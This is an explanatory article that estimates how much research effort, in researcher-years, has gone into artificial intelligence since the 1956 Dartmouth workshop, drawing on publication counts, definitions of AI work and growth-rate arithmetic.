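# How much research has gone into artificial intelligence since 1956

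## Why add up the effort spent on AI since 1956, and in what unit?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as understanding language, reasoning and learning. Most histories date it from the summer of 1956, when a small group of mathematicians and engineers met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The field has since grown from a few dozen people to many thousands, but nobody kept a continuous count. Anyone who wants to know how many people have done AI research, or how many years they have worked on it in total, has to estimate the number from papers, society memberships, conference attendance, doctorates, budgets and company headcounts. These estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

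### The Dartmouth workshop

John McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, had the idea of a summer study and chose the name "artificial intelligence" for it. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), he, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked for a "2 month, 10 man study". Their working conjecture was that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it.

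The Rockefeller Foundation granted $7,500, roughly half of what the organisers wanted. AIWS gives the proposal's cost estimate as $13,500. McCarthy, in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), remembered asking for $15,000 and doubted that the group spent even the $7,500. According to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), the grant went mainly to the academics' summer salaries and expenses, while companies paid their own staff.

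McCarthy lost his list of who came to the Dartmouth summer project, but Grace Solomonoff reconstructed the attendance from participants' notes in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. Ray Solomonoff wrote down twenty names, but only he, Minsky and McCarthy stayed for the full eight weeks or so, from about 18 June to 17 August. Trenchard More took attendance for two of those weeks, and his entries add up to 44 person-days over ten weekdays, an average of between four and five people a day. If those two weeks were typical, the whole summer's sessions took up about 35 person-weeks, or two-thirds of one person's year. Including work done outside the sessions, the field's founding event, with its twenty participants, probably amounted to about one person-year of work.

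The year 1956 is a convenient place to start counting because from then on the field had a name and people who said they worked on it. The Dartmouth workshop that year did not set off a jump in activity. McCarthy recalled in 1987 that there was no real joint work, that people already working on AI mostly continued as before, and that those who mainly worked on other problems did not take it up. Nearly two decades later, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, he thought its main result was the concept of AI as a branch of science. In that sense, Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* can call the meeting the birth of the field.

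### Reasons for measuring effort

Muehlhauser and Sinick (2014) argued in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the safety of advanced AI, that funding, computing power and "quality-adjusted researcher years" are more relevant inputs to AI progress than the calendar years by which people often judge its pace. According to the National Research Council, when McCarthy and Minsky set up the AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957, they had a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and supervised some of a group of six graduate students. A count of calendar years gives a year of work on that scale the same weight as a year of work by many thousands of people.

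Muehlhauser and Sinick had a second reason, unrelated to forecasting. If a few funders pay for most AI research, or a few groups produce most of it, anyone who wants the field to take more account of its long-term social consequences knows whom to approach. For this purpose, the distribution of effort matters more than the total.

Davidson (2021) made the forecasting use more exact in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The report estimates the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Davidson imagined someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and each year hears only how much has gone into AI research, in researcher-years and computing power for example, and whether anyone has built AGI yet. He asked what that person should believe in 2021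 about the years ahead. Decades of failure are a reason for doubt, but how strong a reason depends on how much people tried in those decades and how much more they are about to try. The estimate also depends on the unit. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was about 4% when he counted past effort in calendar years and about 8% when he counted it in researcher-years.

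There are good reasons not to rely on researcher-years alone. A plain sum treats all researchers as equal, which is why Muehlhauser and Sinick wanted to adjust for quality. They also pointed to signs that the average researcher across all of science has become less productive over time, with longer training and more co-authors per paper. AI has also borrowed methods from other fields, notably statistics, and counts of AI researchers leave out the researchers in those fields. Davidson hedged too, giving equal weight to calendar time, researcher-years and computing power in his central case.

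### The units

A **headcount** is the number of people at work at a given time, whatever share of their time goes to research. A **full-time equivalent** adjusts the headcount for that share. The standard definitions come from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook governments use for research statistics. As UNESCO's *Researchers (in full-time equivalent) per million inhabitants* sets them out, the full-time equivalent is the hours people actually spend on research and development divided by the hours conventionally worked in the same period. A professor who spends two days a week on research and three on teaching adds 1 to the headcount and 0.4 to the full-time equivalent.

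The OECD also divides research staff into researchers (trained scientists and engineers), technicians, and other supporting staff. The two programmers and the secretary at MIT contributed to AI research, but under these definitions at least the secretary was not a researcher. Estimates based on a budget or a company's payroll can easily count all three groups together.

A **researcher-year** is one person doing research full time for one year, or the equivalent in part-time work. **Cumulative effort** is the sum of all researcher-years from a starting year, here 1956, to a given year. Both the yearly number and the running total can be reported as "researchers", so they are easy to confuse. A field that employs 1,000 full-time researchers for ten years has a yearly number of 1,000 throughout and a cumulative effort of 10,000 researcher-years. A third count, the number of different people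 who ever worked in the field, would be 1,000 if nobody left and several thousand if most left after two or three years.

### From a yearly number to a running total

When a field grows steadily, its present size and its growth rate are enough to give the running total. Suppose that the workforce is now L, in full-time equivalents, and has long grown at a continuous rate g. Then s years ago it was L·e^(−gs), and adding up all past years gives

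C = ∫₀^∞ L·e^(−gs) ds = L / g

where C is cumulative effort. The share of C that comes from the last s years is 1 − e^(−gs). It reaches one half at s = ln 2 / g, or about 0.69/g, which is also the time in which the workforce doubles.

If a field has 100,000 researchers and has been growing by 20% a year, its continuous growth rate is the natural logarithm of 1.2, or about 0.182. Its cumulative effort is then 100,000 / 0.182, or about 550,000 researcher-years, and half of that comes from the last 0.69 / 0.182 = 3.8 years. Using 0.20 in the formula instead would give 500,000, which is about a tenth too low. The running total also grows by 20% a year, so it increases about sixfold in a decade.

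The same arithmetic applies to science as a whole. In 1961 the historian of science Derek J. de Solla Price estimated that the number of scientists doubles about every 15 years, and concluded that 80 to 90% of all scientists who had ever lived were still alive (Muehlhauser and Sinick quote his findings from a secondary source). At that rate, the total doubles three times in 45 years, roughly a working life, so only an eighth of it comes from before those years. At 20% growth a year, three doublings take less than twelve years.

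No real field grows at one rate for seventy years, and AI has had slumps as well as booms. The formula still works for each period of steady growth, where the effort is the workforce at the end minus the workforce at the beginning, divided by g. If the workforce in the example had grown by 5% a year from 1956 to 2012 and by 20% a year since then to reach the same 100,000 researchers, it would have had about 7,800 researchers in 2012. The total as of 2026 would be about 655,000 researcher-years instead of 550,000. Less than a quarter of that effort would have come before 2012, even though that period was four times as long as the one since.

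### What another starting date would change

The starting date affects the total less than one might expect, because recent years account for most of it. Davidson defines the start as the date before which failure to build AGI has almost no bearing on the chance of later success. Besides 1956, he considered 1945, the date of the first digital computer, and 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable.

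Starting the count in 1945 instead of 1956 would add eleven years but very little work. The Dartmouth proposal names about ten people, and one group, who had already studied networks of artificial neurons. But McCarthy recalled in 1987 that continuous work with stored-program computers began only in 1954, with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and that Newell was the first computer-based AI professional. Others wrote papers on the side. Even if fifty people had spent half their time on this work for all eleven years, they would have added 275 researcher-years, or one two-thousandth of the total in the example above.

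Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 leaves out 44 years, but the share of the effort this omits depends on how fast the field grew. If it grew by 20% a year throughout, less than 1% of the effort up to 2026 came before 2000. If it grew by 5% a year, about a quarter did. The starting date matters more to a forecaster who measures effort in percentage increases, because the number of such increases depends on how small the total was at the start.

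Davidson calculated how the choice of start year affects forecasts by calendar year. With a prior probability of 1 in 300 that the first year of research would produce AGI, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4.1% for a 1945 start, 4.2% for 1956 and 4.8% for 2000. With a more optimistic prior of 1 in 100, the figures were 8.4%, 8.9% and 12%.

Davidson also tried starting the count in 5000 BC, arguing that people have always wanted to automate their work. Counting each of those nearly 7,000 years equally made AGI look almost hopeless. He thought this was misleading because ancient societies made technical progress much more slowly, so he weighted each year by world population, among other measures. Weighted by population, the years before 1956 were equivalent to 168 modern years. The same reasoning supports measuring AI research in researcher-years, which weights each of the seventy years since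 Dartmouth by the number of people doing the research.

### The records that survive

That correction requires the number of researchers in each year, and no source covers the whole period. The existing series start and end at different dates.

| Period | Record | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Notes and letters of the Dartmouth participants (Solomonoff) | People at one event |
| 1956–1995 | Doctoral dissertations in AI and related fields at US universities (National Research Council) | New entrants |
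| 1965–2010 | Papers in a bibliographic database, Microsoft Academic Search (Muehlhauser and Sinick) | Output |
| 1976–1996 | US patents related to AI (National Research Council) | Commercial output |
| 1981 onwards | National surveys of researchers in full-time equivalents (UNESCO) | Researchers in all fields |
| 1984–1988 | US federal spending on AI research, by agency (National Research Council) | Money |
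| 1996–2011 | US National Science Foundation budget for information and intelligent systems (Muehlhauser and Sinick) | Money, only part of it for AI |

Of these, only the dissertations go back to the beginning, and they cover one country. The national surveys are the only continuing series that counts people at work. They classify researchers by sector, field of science, sex and age, but have no separate category for AI. Many developing countries do not run them regularly, and UNESCO sometimes has to estimate full-time equivalents from headcounts for regional and global totals. For the 1960s and 1970s there is little besides dissertations, papers and the budgets of individual programmes. More may survive in archives, since the National Research Council noted that few histories of AI had drawn on the original papers of researchers, funders or publishers.

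Neither attempt to use such material produced a direct estimate of how fast the number of AI researchers had grown. Muehlhauser and Sinick wrote that they had not looked deeply enough to make one, and offered as a "very weak proxy" the growth of all researchers in OECD countries, about 3.3% a year between 1995 and 2005. Davidson found sources for the number of researchers at a particular time, for conference attendance and for papers, but none that reported the growth in researchers directly. The growth rates he could infer ranged from 3% to 21% a year. For a field of 100,000 researchers in 2026, steady growth at 21% a year implies about 525,000 researcher-years since 1956, while 3% implies about 3 million.

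## Which work counts as AI research?

Estimates differ partly because they count different people. Some might include a statistician who proves theorems about learning from data or an engineer who keeps a computing cluster running, and others might not. Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) noted in *AI on AI* that the field has no widely accepted criteria or taxonomy to settle such cases. Anyone making a tally therefore has to choose whom to include, and that choice can change the result severalfold.

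### AI and its cognate disciplines

Muehlhauser and Sinick called three fields close to AI "cognate disciplines": machine learning and pattern recognition, computer vision, and natural language and speech. Microsoft Academic Search, the database behind most of their 2014 figures, had a separate heading for each. Muehlhauser and Sinick compared the entries under AI, with and without the cognate disciplines, with the entries under computer science.

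| Measure | AI alone, as a share of computer science | AI with cognate disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| Publications, 2005–2010 | about 10% | about 20% |
| Authors | 16% | 39% |
| Journals | 8% | 13% |
| Leading conferences | 10% | 16% |
| Organisations | 63% | 192% |

Adding the related disciplines doubles the field's share of publications from 10% to 20%, and these percentages were roughly the same back to 1990. But Microsoft listed some papers under several headings, so Muehlhauser and Sinick could not say which figure was more representative.

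The author figures have the same problem in a worse form. The database had 1.6 million authors in computer science and 0.26 million (16%) in AI. Muehlhauser and Sinick got 39% by adding up the authors under all four headings, about 620,000 in total. That sum counts each person once for every heading they had published under, so some people could be counted four times. The number of different people must lie between 260,000 (if everyone under the other three headings had also published under AI) and 620,000 (if nobody had published under more than one). If the average author appeared under one and a half headings, it would be about 415,000, or 26% of computer science authors.

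Even for AI alone, the author share is well above the publication share, probably because people with a single AI paper are counted as authors along with people who wrote mostly about AI. The organisations figure is stranger, since AI organisations cannot outnumber computer science organisations if AI is part of computer science. A university with groups in all four fields may appear four times, but that would not explain the 63% for AI alone. Muehlhauser and Sinick called the high ratio a puzzle.

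Two measures from outside the database are closer to the lower publication figure. Muehlhauser and Sinick estimated that AI received 9% of the US National Science Foundation's computer science funding in 2011. They assumed that a third of one division's budget went to AI. They also estimated that AI work had won six of 46 Turing Awards, the best-known prize in computer science, or 13%. Their list of AI winners, however, covers seven awards. One of the seven went to Robin Milner for machine-assisted proof, which others might not call AI.

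### How people sort papers

People who count AI papers usually search for keywords, take everything from certain conferences or journals, rely on categories that authors chose, or train a program to recognise AI papers. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested four methods on about 73 million publications since 2010.

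| Method | Rule for calling a paper AI | Papers found | Precision | Recall | Recall on top AI conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Title or abstract contains one of 104 English or 35 Chinese terms | 2.5 million | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Fields of study | AI or machine learning is among the three subfields closest to its text | 2.7 million | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| Trained classifier | A language model trained on labelled papers predicts that it is AI | 2.7 million | 89% | 87% | 81% |
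| Citation clusters | Most papers in its citation cluster look like AI | 1.7 million | 89% | 72% | 76% |

Precision is the share of the papers a method finds that really are AI papers, and recall is the share of all AI papers that it finds. For both columns, Schoeberl and colleagues treated the categories on the preprint server arXiv as correct. Authors choose these categories and volunteer editors check them. The classifier was trained on the same categories.

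For a tally, the ratio of recall to precision matters most. If a method counts F papers and the true number is T, the number of correct finds is both F × precision and T × recall, so F/T = recall/precision. On arXiv papers, the keyword search count is therefore 62/79, or 78%, of the true number. The classifier's count is 98% of the true number, because it wrongly includes almost as many papers as it misses. These errors may not cancel out on other kinds of paper.

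The four methods largely found different papers, even though three of their totals are within 10% of one another. Only 49% of the keyword results also appeared in the fields-of-study results. The database contains 5 million papers that at least one method flagged, 2.6 million that two or more flagged, and about 595,000 that all four flagged, so the loosest count is more than eight times the strictest.

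Sorting papers by venue also produces errors. The classifier rejected conference papers including a theoretical paper on optimisation from a leading machine-learning conference and a study of an anonymous online marketplace from a web conference. The optimisation paper counts as machine learning by most definitions, but the marketplace study has little to do with AI beyond its venue.

Counting papers by the categories their authors chose still requires deciding which categories to include. Schoeberl and colleagues used six arXiv categories, including robotics and computer vision. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) used four in one of its checks, and the two lists share only artificial intelligence and machine learning. The OECD's AI observatory applies a stricter rule to the database OpenAlex, counting a paper on vision, speech or language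 only if it also carries an AI or machine-learning tag (*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, 2025). Keyword lists also vary. Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues compared 214 phrases from the OECD with another published list and found no match for 113 of them (*Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences*, 2023).

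Better classifiers still mislabel many papers. Toney-Wails and colleagues trained one on labels from GPT, OpenAI's language model, and it beat the arXiv-trained classifier by nine percentage points, but its accuracy was only 82%.

A change of method or data sources can halve the published count of AI research. The AI Index is a yearly report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), with publication counts from CSET. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gave 200,000 AI publications for 2010 and almost 500,000 for 2021. CSET then changed both its method and its data sources, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gave 88,000 for 2010 and just over 240,000 for 2022. Stanford HAI wrote that the numbers "differ slightly", but the new figure for 2021 works out at about 240,000, half the old one. Growth between 2010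 and 2021 hardly changed, at about 9% a year in both versions. Anyone who joined the two series would wrongly conclude that AI research had fallen by about half in 2022.

### Methods and applications

The count depends more on whether it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields than on whether it includes the cognate disciplines. *Quantifying the Benefit* checked 100 papers that a phrase search had flagged as AI and found that 14 were in AI or a cognate field, 69 applied AI to something else and 17 were false positives. Including the applications raises the number of AI papers about sixfold, from 14 to 83. With a sample this small, the true factor could be anywhere from about four to ten.

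The effect on researcher-years is probably smaller, because a biologist who uses a neural network spends much of the project on biology. If AI work took up a fifth of the research time on the 69 application papers, they would add about as much AI effort as the other 14 papers, and the factor would fall from six to two.

Hajkowicz and colleagues found at least one of the OECD's phrases in 3.1 million of 137 million peer-reviewed publications from 1960 to 2021. In 2010 the phrases appeared in 16% of computer science publications, a share between Muehlhauser and Sinick's two publication figures. By 2021 they appeared in 26% of publications in computer science, 7% in physics and astronomy, and 2.7% in medicine. For 2025, the United Nations University cites an AI Index figure of 5.8 to 8.8% of research output in the natural sciences.

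Papers that use AI are no harder to find than papers about AI itself. The classifier in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) scored 0.875 against expert labels on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, and CSET's classifier scored 0.88 at finding papers about AI. Deciding which papers that use AI to count is more difficult. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) sorts them into three modes: foundational, adaptation and tool. A chemist's redesign of a network to suit molecules, for example, could count as adaptation.

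Such mixed cases date back to the field's early years. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes DENDRAL, a program begun in 1965 to work out the structure of organic molecules. Chemists, geneticists and computer scientists developed it over almost ten years and published results in chemistry journals. Although DENDRAL was an application to chemistry, it also led to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem.

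### Products, hardware and data

The OECD's *Frascati Manual* counts work as research and development if it is novel, creative, systematic, uncertain in its outcome and reproducible. Inventing a way to train a model usually meets these criteria, while retraining last month's model on new data usually does not. However, company payroll records rarely separate the two kinds of work.

Budgets separate kinds of work, but unreliably. The US government spent $274 million on AI research in 1988, of which $86 million went to basic research, so counting only basic research would leave out about two-thirds of the money. The National Research Council called the categories somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence. Counts of public code also depend on which projects are included. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted about 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub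 in 2025, most of them personal or experimental, but only 206,880 that at least ten users had starred.

The $274 million includes the Strategic Computing Program, a military programme whose aims covered parallel computers and microelectronics as well as vision and speech. Without it, the total would be $159 million. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* treats chip design and fabrication as a separate topic from AI. A tally that includes hardware needs a limit, since AI also depends on general-purpose chips and the factories that make them. One workable limit is to count only chips and computing systems built mainly for AI.

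People who label images or grade a model's answers do work that many AI systems depend on, but they are not researchers by the OECD's definition. Counting them can greatly inflate the total for a small project. If five full-time researchers employ 100 labellers for ten hours a week each, the labellers add 25 full-time equivalents, based on a 40-hour week. A count from the payroll then gives 30 full-time equivalents instead of five.

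### Students and part-time researchers

A tally that left out students would miss most university research. If a professor who counts as 0.4 of a full-time researcher supervises five doctoral students who each spend four days a week on research, the students add 4.0, making the group's total eleven times as large. Undergraduates and students on taught courses mostly learn existing methods, so there is little reason to count more than the time they spend on a research project.

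### Projects aimed at AGI

A forecaster interested in AGI might want to count only the people trying to build it. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list all such projects with their goals, size and attention to safety. It counted 45 projects, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published it. An update, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72 active projects.

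Almost all of that increase came from a wider search rather than growth in the number of projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched GitHub and the company database Crunchbase, and asked readers of the first survey for suggestions. These new methods accounted for 26 of the 72 projects, so the old ones would have found only 46. The researchers concluded in retrospect that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017. They considered 72 a lower bound too, and separately listed a large group of projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so.

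The survey counts projects rather than people, even though the largest project had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. It also leaves out work on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) unless the project said it was trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded this work because there was too much of it to survey and it would have dominated the results. The omission is serious for a measure of progress towards AGI, because the leading AI companies now build their models with deep learning.

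AGI has also gone from a fringe idea to a rallying cry for leading AI labs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025). The website Keep the Future Human lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as aiming for AGI, but notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term and uses "powerful AI" instead. A count based on the term "AGI" would include one company's whole staff but leave out a competitor doing much the same work.

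### Labels that changed

The name "artificial intelligence" has the same weakness over a longer period. The National Research Council noted that engineers who built intelligent systems with methods from statistics, information theory and pattern recognition often did not consider themselves AI researchers. Their work contributed much to speech recognition. In the early 1970s, James and Janet Baker at Carnegie Mellon University began recognising speech with hidden Markov models, which infer a sequence of unseen states, such as words, from the probabilities of the sounds they produce. The National Research Council traces the theory behind these models to mathematicians at a defence research institute, and quotes a later account that the Bakers' choice differed greatly from AI thinking at the university.

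Many foundational AI papers never mention "artificial intelligence", according to *DeepDiveAI* (2024). *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (2023) found the phrase in under 10% of the papers flagged as AI, and "neural network" in 45%. Labels also fall out of favour. Some users of expert systems began calling them knowledge-based systems because the old name overstated what the systems could do.

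Counting research by whether it is labeled AI mixes changes in the amount of research with changes in what researchers call it. Suppose 5,000 people worked on machine learning in both 1995 and 2020, but only a fifth of them called it AI in 1995 and all of them did in 2020. The count would rise fivefold even though the number of researchers stayed the same.

### Five cases

A speech-recognition engineer at IBM in 1975 builds statistical models of word sequences full time and does not call the work AI. CSET's keyword list includes "speech recognition", and Microsoft had a heading for it among the fields related to AI, but a count based only on the AI heading would probably leave this engineer out.

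A knowledge engineer in 1986 interviews a company's specialists and enters their rules into a ready-made expert-system program. Everyone involved calls this AI, though it produces a working system and no new method.

**A support-vector-machine theorist in 1998** works in a statistics department, spends three days a week on research and calls the subject statistics. Support vector machines sort data into classes by finding the boundary that separates them most widely. A keyword search would find papers that name the technique, but CSET's classifier might reject the more abstract ones, as it did the optimisation paper.

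**An engineer working on ad ranking in 2016** trains models to predict which ads people will click on. The engineer spends four days a week on the product and one on new machine-learning methods, and publishes the methods at a data-mining conference without calling them AI.

**A cluster engineer at an AI lab in 2025** spends four days a week keeping thousands of chips working together and the fifth developing new ways to divide training among them. If the lab says it is building AGI, the engineer could count as full-time AGI staff, although only a fifth of the job is research on AI methods.

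### Three definitions

All three definitions measure people's time in full-time equivalents. They include the time doctoral students spend on research, and exclude data labellers, administrators and people who only use finished AI products. Each definition contains the one before it.

- **Narrow:** research on general methods for AI, including their theory and evaluation, that the researcher, publisher or funder called artificial intelligence at the time. A database's AI heading, without the cognate disciplines, comes closest to it.
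- **Middle:** research on such methods in AI or any cognate discipline, whatever people called it at the time. The cognate disciplines are machine learning (including neural networks and pattern recognition), computer vision, language and speech processing, and the parts of robotics concerned with perception, learning and planning. Engineers count for the time they spend designing and running experiments for this research.
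- **Broad:** everything in the middle definition, plus the time that researchers in other fields spend adapting or applying AI methods, and the time that engineers spend developing AI systems for use or designing and running chips and computing systems built mainly for AI. Some of this work is not research in the OECD's sense.

The table shows how many researcher-years each of the five people adds in one year. The five are borderline cases, so the definitions differ more here than they would for the field as a whole.

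| Case | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition engineer, 1975 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Knowledge engineer, 1986 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Support-vector-machine theorist, 1998 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Advertising-ranking engineer, 2016 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Cluster engineer, 2025 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

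## What do publication counts say about the number of researchers?

Publications are the only record of AI work that covers many countries and nearly all the years since 1956, but they measure output. To estimate the number of researchers from the number of papers, one needs to know how many authors a paper has, how many papers an author writes and how much of their time authors spend on AI. Nobody recorded this information for most of the period.

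### Publication series since 1960

The longest series covers 1960 to 2021 and comes from Hajkowicz and colleagues, who searched The Lens, an open database of scholarly work, for the OECD's AI phrases. AI papers made up 0.02% of all publications in 1960, stayed under 1% until 1995, and reached 3% by 2017 and 5.3% by 2021. Their number grew by an average of 17% a year before 2017 and 26% a year from 2017 to 2021. Over half of the 3.1 million papers came out in the last five years of the series, which implies roughly half a million in 2021.

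The 17% figure may be too high. If Hajkowicz and colleagues took a simple average of the yearly growth rates, swings in output would inflate the result. For example, a count that rises by 50% one year and falls by a third the next ends where it started, but its average growth is about 8% a year. Such swings were probably common in the 1960s, when there were few papers.

In the Microsoft Academic Search data that Muehlhauser and Sinick used, the number of papers under the AI heading more than doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, then grew by about 50% every five years until 2010. Growth was therefore at least 15% a year until 1995 and about 8% a year after that, which amounts to at least a 200-fold increase over the 45 years. Papers on machine learning and pattern recognition followed a similar trend.

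Two series of publication counts come from Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's database of abstracts and citations. *A brief historical overview of artificial intelligence research* (Jayabalasingham and colleagues, 2019) found more than 600,000 AI publications from 1998 to 2017. Annual output was about 60,000 by the end of that period and had grown by 12.9% a year over the last five years, compared with 2.3% for research as a whole. Hajkowicz and colleagues also cite an AI Index count from Scopus, which rose almost twelvefold over the twenty years to 2019, or about 13% a year.

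Stanford HAI's AI Index now uses OpenAlex. Its 2026 report gives about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an average growth of 8.8% a year, although growth in the last year was only 6.3%. These figures cover English-language computer science, and a program picks out the AI papers by matching titles and abstracts to a list of topics. By this count, AI made up 40.9% of computer science in 2024. Muehlhauser and Sinick's figure for 2005–2010 was 10%, but the definitions differ, so the two figures don't show that AI's share quadrupled. Applications of AI are growing faster, with UNU citing an AI Index figure of 26% growth in AI-related natural science papers in 2025.

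Only arXiv has figures for 2026, but it has almost none for the early decades. *Article statistics for 1995* lists 254 computer science articles for the whole year, and *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823. The January count rose from 526 in 2011 (*Article statistics for 2011*) to 4,635 in 2022 (*Article statistics for 2022*) and 8,432 in 2025, growing about 22% a year in both periods. ArXiv's count grew much faster than OpenAlex's, probably because many computer scientists who already wrote papers began posting them on arXiv.

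| Period | Database | What it counts | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–2021 | The Lens | Papers in any field with an OECD phrase | 17%, then 26% from 2017 |
| 1965–2010 | Microsoft Academic Search | Papers under the AI heading | At least 15%, then 8% from 1995 |
| 1998–2017 | Scopus | Elsevier's selection of AI papers | 12.9% in the last five years |
| 2010–2021 | CSET's database | Papers that CSET's methods identified as AI | 9% |
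| 2013–2024 | OpenAlex | AI papers in English-language computer science | 8.8% |
| 2011–2025 | arXiv | All computer science preprints | 22% |

These counts are too different to join directly, but their growth rates can be chained. If AI papers grew at Muehlhauser and Sinick's rates until 2010 and by 9% a year after that, output in 2024 was about 720 times that of 1965. Growth over the whole period then averages 11.8% a year, close to the 11.4% Davidson used in his forecast.

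### From papers to researcher-years

The number of distinct authors of AI papers in a year is P × a / p, where P is the number of AI papers that year, a is the average number of authors per paper, and p is the average number of AI papers per author. P × a gives the number of authorships, meaning names on papers. Dividing by p is necessary because many people have their name on several papers.

Some active researchers publish nothing in a given year, because a project failed, a paper is still under review or an employer keeps the work secret. If f is the share of active researchers who do publish, dividing by f gives the headcount. Finally, multiplying by t, the average share of working time that these people spend on AI research, gives the year's effort in researcher-years:

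E = (P × a × t) / (p × f)

A count of everyone who has ever published needs a different correction, for how long each person worked in the field and how much of that time they spent on research. The 260,000 AI authors in Microsoft Academic Search included people who wrote one paper as students and then left the field. If the average author worked on AI for three years and spent 40% of that time on research, they contributed 312,000 researcher-years in total. The total would be 52,000 if the average were one year at 20%, and 936,000 if it were six years at 60%.

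Authors also outnumber research jobs. The same database had 1.6 million computer science authors, while Muehlhauser and Sinick cite a US Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 26,700 computer and information science researchers in the United States. Even if the United States had only a tenth of these jobs worldwide, there would have been six authors for every job. Part of the gap is due to professors and students, whom that category excludes, and to authors who had retired or changed fields. But many of the others must have been occasional contributors.

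### A worked example for 2024

Stanford HAI's count of 258,000 publications for 2024 comes closest to the middle definition of AI research, since it includes machine learning, vision and language processing. It leaves out work in languages other than English and work outside computer science. The other four values are assumptions: four authors per paper, 1.6 AI papers per author that year, 75% of active researchers publishing, and 40% of working time spent on AI research.

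1. 258,000 papers × 4 authors = 1,032,000 authorships.
2. 1,032,000 / 1.6 = 645,000 distinct authors.
3. 645,000 / 0.75 = a headcount of 860,000.
4. 860,000 × 0.4 = 344,000 researcher-years.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Quantity | Value used | Alternatives | Researcher-years in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 4 | 3 or 5 | 258,000 or 430,000 |
| AI papers per author | 1.6 | 2.4 or 1.2 | 229,000 or 459,000 |
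| Share of researchers who publish that year | 75% | 90% or 50% | 287,000 or 516,000 |
| Share of time spent on AI research | 40% | 20% or 60% | 172,000 or 516,000 |

Of the four assumptions, the time share affects the result most, and bibliographic databases don't record it. If all four err in the same direction, the result can be as low as 72,000 or as high as 1.29 million, an 18-fold range.

These results are easier to judge when divided by the number of papers. The main case implies 1.3 researcher-years per paper, the lowest 0.28 (a little over three months) and the highest 5. Neither three months nor five years seems likely as an average, though individual papers can take that little or that much work. Surveying AI researchers about how much time went into their latest paper, including co-authors' time and failed attempts, could replace all four assumptions.

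Data from the company Zeki, cited by Stanford HAI, provide a rough check on the number of distinct authors. Zeki identified AI authors and inventors outside China from their papers, datasets and models. For 2025, the 21 countries in Stanford HAI's chart add up to about 523,000 people, including 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. China accounted for 29% of the 2024 AI publications whose country was known. If it had the same share of the people, the total would be about 740,000, not far above the 645,000 in the example. The two totals may be close partly by luck, since Zeki's figures include inventors who may not publish, but cover only those it considers "top" talent.

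### Errors that change over time

If a database always missed a third of AI papers, its totals would be too low but its growth rates would be correct. Growth rates become inaccurate when the relative size of an error changes, and several errors in publication counts have changed a lot since 1956.

Databases cover recent decades better than early ones. Muehlhauser and Sinick quote a 2008 comparison that found Scopus covered more journals than its rivals, but only for articles published after 1995. Older records often lack abstracts, so a phrase search has less text to match. If a database contained 40% of the AI papers from 1970 and 90% of those from 2020, it would overstate annual growth over those fifty years by about 1.6 percentage points.

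Measuring AI as a share of all publications removes some of this error, as long as coverage of AI improved no faster than coverage of other fields. In The Lens, AI's share grew by about 9.6% a year from 1960 to 2021. Muehlhauser and Sinick quote an OECD figure of 3.3% a year for growth in the total number of researchers from 1995 to 2005. If that rate held throughout 1960 to 2021 and papers per researcher stayed the same, the number of AI researchers grew by about 13% a year. This figure includes scientists who apply AI in other fields.

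Early indexes mostly covered journals, but much AI research appeared in conference proceedings or in laboratories' own reports. Even in 2013, conferences accounted for 36.6% of AI publications, according to Stanford HAI. Because conference papers are missing from indexes of the 1960s and 1970s, early AI research looks smaller than it was and later growth looks faster.

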